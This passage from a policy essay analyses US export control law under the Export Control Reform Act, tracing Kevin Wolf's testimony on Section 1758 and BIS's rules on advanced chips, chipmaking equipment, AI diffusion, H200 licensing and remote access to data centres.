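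These figures suggest that other departments rarely fought BIS over individual licences, but they don't show whether the licensing rules were strict enough. The exchange also concerned only licences for items that were already controlled. A bureau reluctant to refuse licences may well be reluctant to create new licence requirements, but neither Nikakhtar nor Coonen offered evidence that this reluctance had delayed the controls under Section 1758.

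### The list that Congress did or did not ask for

Rafaelof's table of unfinished work included two tasks for BIS: finalising a list of emerging technologies and a list of foundational ones. Hanke said that the people who wrote FIRRMA had expected such lists. Wolf replied that the Export Control Reform Act requires a continuing process that adds items to the ordinary Commerce Control List. He is right about the text, and Pelter read it the same way.

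But the critics complained about speed as well as format, and a continuing process can still be slow. Wolf saw that people wanted to know what BIS had identified under the section, and suggested that BIS mark those entries with a code or list them on a web page, which would have taken little effort. Some law firms had guessed that the imagery software was the first emerging technology under the Act, although BIS's rule did not say so. Pelter later included it in his 37.

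Wolf told the commission that he did not know why BIS took more than two years even to ask for comments on foundational technologies. In November 2019 he had thought BIS might be aiming to propose rules on them by February 2020, but by then it had still not asked for comments.

Wolf advised Congress to show both "patience and vigilance". Some patience was reasonable, because the Biden administration was then less than eight months old and BIS had no Senate-confirmed head. But Wolf didn't say what Congress should expect to see or by when, which made vigilance harder and meant a committee could keep waiting for years.

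### How Wolf's view widened

In 2019 Wolf stressed the link between controls and military uses, and he warned against using controls as trade policy. When *Inside U.S. Trade* asked him that November whether Commerce was setting an extraordinarily high bar for emerging technologies, he said the answer depended on one's definition of national security. He also said Congress had meant the Act to cover only technologies not widely available abroad.

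By September 2021, Wolf was placing more emphasis on how broadly the law could apply. He said the standard in Section 1758 was much shorter than the Act's general policy statement but potentially "much broader in scope". He told the commission that the United States needed to start considering economic factors it shared with its allies when deciding what to control. In 2018, he had told Congress that jobs played no part in licensing decisions.

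In *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), Wolf said that the security objectives of export controls should expand because the technologies and the threats had changed since the 1990s. He also said that the clear statement of objectives he had asked for in 2021 "has largely occurred", and traced it to a September 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, and that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible".

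Wolf's "largely" is fair for chips and computing. By his account, the policy since autumn 2022 had been to stop or delay China's production of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, AI computing hardware and supercomputers, which is specific enough to guide the people writing the rules. "Largely" overstates the case for the other fields on the 2018 list. Sullivan had named biotechnology and clean energy as equally important, but Wolf thought controls on biotechnology were uncertain. In April 2023 Sullivan also promised that controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance". An official deciding what to do about robotics would reach a different answer under that limit than under a policy of keeping the largest possible lead.

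Circumstances partly explain why Wolf's position changed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and 37 other countries imposed controls on ordinary industrial goods, which showed that allies could act together outside the regimes. The Biden administration was also willing to state wider aims. But Wolf had begun to shift by September 2021, before any of this. And by his own account, the Chinese policies he cites as the reason for wider controls were largely why Congress wrote Section 1758 in 2018.

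Wolf seems to have changed his mind about what national security should cover, or at least about what he would recommend in public. But he still opposed protectionism, and said in 2024 that a control meant only to help American industry would end up hurting it because no ally would join. He also still wanted officials to settle the purpose of a control before choosing which items it would cover.

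If the purpose became clear in September 2022, critics have been able to judge BIS's pace since then even by Wolf's test.

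## The Act as the legal basis for AI chip and semiconductor controls

In October 2022, within a month of Sullivan's speech, BIS turned it into a rule imposing new unilateral U.S. controls on China's advanced chip and computing industries. In *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, Wolf (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee that Congress had discussed this kind of control when it wrote Section 1758, even though BIS had used other powers in the Act.

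### What the October 2022 rule covers

In Wolf's terms, a classical dual-use control applies to an item closely connected to a weapon. A strategic control applies further back in the supply chain, where the goods are ordinary commercial products. He traced the October 2022 rule back through five stages:

1. advanced computers, which engineers need to design modern military equipment
2. the chips in those computers and in the military equipment itself
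3. the equipment that makes the chips
4. the items needed to produce that equipment
5. help from US persons in developing, producing or repairing it

Wolf says that export controls have "three legs": lists, end uses and end users. BIS used all three, because a list alone could not have covered the many widely available goods that go into a chip factory. It listed advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It required licences for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for making advanced chips in China. For certain Chinese companies on the Entity List, it also claimed control over foreign-made goods produced with American technology or equipment.

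Under these rules, an American supplier could sell an unlisted pump to a Chinese factory that made older chips, but needed a licence if it knew the factory made advanced ones. An American engineer also needed a licence to help the advanced factory, even if the work involved only foreign machines that the United States did not control, though a Dutch engineer could do the same work without one.

### Two routes through the Act

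Section 1753 lets the government regulate exports of anything under US jurisdiction, and Section 1754 supplies the tools, such as a control list and licence requirements. According to Wolf, BIS used these general powers instead of Section 1758 "so that it would not need to seek public comments before publishing" the rule.

The official record is consistent with this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. It cited Section 1762 of the Act, which exempts export controls from the usual federal procedure of proposing a rule and waiting for comments. BIS did the same when it expanded the controls a year later. The changes in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023, a month before the comment deadline.

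BIS did not say it chose this route to avoid public comment, so the evidence for that motive is Wolf's account. His account is plausible because Congress wrote a comment period into Section 1758 itself, and a general exemption would not obviously override it. But the comment period may have been less of an obstacle than he suggests. BIS had already asked the public about AI chips in 2018 and could have argued that this met the requirement, although the 2018 notice had not proposed a control on any chip.

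Section 1758 would also have been too narrow to support the whole rule. It authorises controls on exports and transfers of an identified technology, which would not cover an American engineer working on a foreign machine. BIS needed the Act's general provisions on the activities of US persons to control that work. Those provisions concern weapons of mass destruction, among other things.

### Whether the rule did what Congress wanted

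Wolf concluded that, whichever authority BIS had used, the rule imposed, in substance and purpose, "precisely the kind of controls discussed" in 2017 and 2018. It covered emerging and foundational technologies, went beyond the classical export control system and addressed security concerns specific to China. He hoped it would put "to rest for a while" complaints that BIS was not working hard enough, but added that much remained to be done.

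As Wolf told a House subcommittee in May 2023, BIS justified the October 2022 rule partly by pointing to China's merging of civilian and military research, which was also the worry behind the 2018 debate.

His claim about the substance is harder to reconcile with his own reading of the Act. He has said that the standards in Section 1758 rule out unilateral controls on widely available technologies. Yet he told the senators that BIS had needed end-use controls in October 2022 because the items were widely available. On his strict reading, BIS could not have imposed those controls under Section 1758. There is no conflict on the looser reading, under which agencies only have to consider foreign availability.

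The rule is only a partial answer to the critics. It did not address Hanke's example of a Chinese stake in an American quantum computing firm, or most of the other fields on the 2018 list. It also showed that BIS could act quickly under its general powers once the White House had chosen an objective, so it is weak evidence that the continuing search Congress had ordered was working.

### What BIS skipped

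Publishing a proposed rule for comment first would have given Chinese companies months to stock up on chips and equipment, which was a good reason not to do so. Wolf had warned in 2021 that companies respond to controls before they are imposed. But exporters had to follow a very complicated rule before BIS had heard what was wrong with it. Wolf said only that whether BIS should have proposed the rule first "warrants a separate discussion". Later in the same testimony, he recommended that the G7 countries and other allies adopt formal procedures for getting expert advice, so that new controls are technically accurate and take account of foreign suppliers.

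Skipping the foreign-availability step probably mattered more. Dutch and Japanese companies also made chipmaking equipment. When Wolf testified more than four months after the rule, their governments had not completed a reported deal to restrict sales to China. Section 1758 would have required the agencies to consider these suppliers before acting, though it would not have required them to wait for a deal.

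The Act's general policy on economic harm still applied, and Cremean (2026), a law journal article, treats it as a restraint on the general powers as well as on Section 1758. BIS has also made some allowance for foreign supply. Under its end-use rule for chipmaking and supercomputers, it reviews licence applications case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. That helps an American company only after it has applied for a licence, while its foreign competitor may not need one.

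The three-year step would have made little difference, because the review is optional and a regime whose lists apply equally to all countries was unlikely to adopt controls aimed at China. Still, Congress could have used the October 2025 date to ask whether the controls were working.

The consequences for foreign investment mostly remained, because BIS controls the listed chips for "regional stability" and CFIUS law already treats items controlled for that reason as critical technologies. Unlisted goods that need a licence only because of their end use do not count as critical technologies.

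### Controls without allies

Wolf's main reservation about the October 2022 rule was that the United States had acted alone, which he had warned against since 2017. He told the House subcommittee that unilateral controls become ineffective and counterproductive "over different periods of time", but he makes exceptions for human rights and for urgent threats, particularly to American forces. He also attributes this view to the Act, although its wording is milder.

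The United States can make up for some missing allied controls with foreign direct product rules, which cover foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment. Wolf counted ten such rules by February 2023. They can work for years where American suppliers dominate, but they give foreign producers a reason to replace their American inputs. Wolf did not see how such a rule could work for AI software, data sets or algorithms, where there is no American chokepoint.

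Wolf said that, with rare exceptions, allied governments have the legal power to control only items on the regimes' lists, and can restrict their citizens' work with unlisted items only if it contributes to weapons of mass destruction. Even after Russia invaded Ukraine, most had to use sanctions law to control ordinary industrial exports.

The Dutch and Japanese deal, as reported in the press, had the same limits. It covered certain equipment but would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, and neither country would create its own Entity List. Their companies could therefore keep supplying goods and services that American competitors could not.

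Wolf wanted allies to pass laws that would let them impose list-based, end-use and end-user controls together, outside the regimes. His first priority was a common set of controls on goods for military use in countries under an arms embargo. In the longer term he wanted a fifth regime, without Russia, that could target particular countries and address human rights. He and Emily Weinstein, a colleague at CSET, had proposed it in 2022 in an article called "COCOM's Daughter", after the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc.

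They then collected nine objections to the idea. The most serious is that allies have no incentive to join. More controls would cost their companies sales, while staying out would let those companies take business that American firms had to refuse. Wolf replied that this was "not a principled response", which may be true but does not change an ally's incentives. His better answer was to offer members fewer restrictions on trade with one another and better access to markets. He criticised the Biden administration for not publicly discussing any such "carrots".

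Wolf cited investment screening as a precedent for persuading allies to adopt similar controls. In 2018 Congress told the executive branch to encourage allies to review foreign investments, and more than 30 countries then created or strengthened their own systems. But allies were easier to persuade on investment screening, because it can protect a country's own companies whatever its neighbours do. An export control costs a country's exporters money and may achieve little unless the other supplier countries adopt it too.

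### The chip rules of 2025 and 2026

Wolf's last known testimony on the Act was in 2024, before BIS issued the rules below. BIS continued to take public comments only after issuing its rules, or not at all.

| Rule | Authority cited in the Act | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | The Act as a whole | After: effective 13 January, comments until 15 May |
| Licensing of some chips for China, January 2026 | Sections 1753 and 1754(a) | None; BIS cited the Section 1762 exemption |
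| Remote access, November 2026 | An addition to Part 744 of the EAR, which cites the Act as a whole | After: effective 19 November, comments until 19 January 2027 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule, set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also controlled the weights (the numerical values learned in training) of certain advanced closed AI models. Companies generally did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). This made the comment period more useful than it had been in 2022, because companies could object before the rule affected them.

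Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime (Snyder, 2025, *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*). The formal rescission took another 18 months, which caused confusion.

The diffusion rule had moved an older licence requirement to a different section of the EAR. The requirement covered advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were delivered. Exporters asked BIS whether it still applied, and BIS confirmed that it did, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

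BIS then relaxed its policy on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not face delays because of the sale
- shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to US customers
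- an independent American laboratory will check the chip's performance
- the buyer will screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use

Section 1758 would not have prevented this change, because the H200 still needs a licence. The first two conditions would be harder to justify under that section, because they resemble the old "short supply" grounds that it leaves out. BIS defended them on security grounds, arguing that China's computing capabilities should not exceed America's.

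The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) compared the H200 decision with a push in Congress to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to the same kind of hardware, and found "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to accomplish.

BIS took up remote access that November. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company could therefore rent access abroad to chips it was not allowed to buy.

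The new rule uses an end-use control to close much of this gap. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. That is about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule.

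The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Section 1758 doesn't require either of them to help identify emerging and foundational technologies, though it allows other agencies to take part. The rule also rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced.

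Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements "contestable". The firm also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across linked sites. BIS will have little time to act on those comments, because the comment period closes on 19 January 2027 and data centres already serving such customers above the threshold must have a licence by 17 February to continue.
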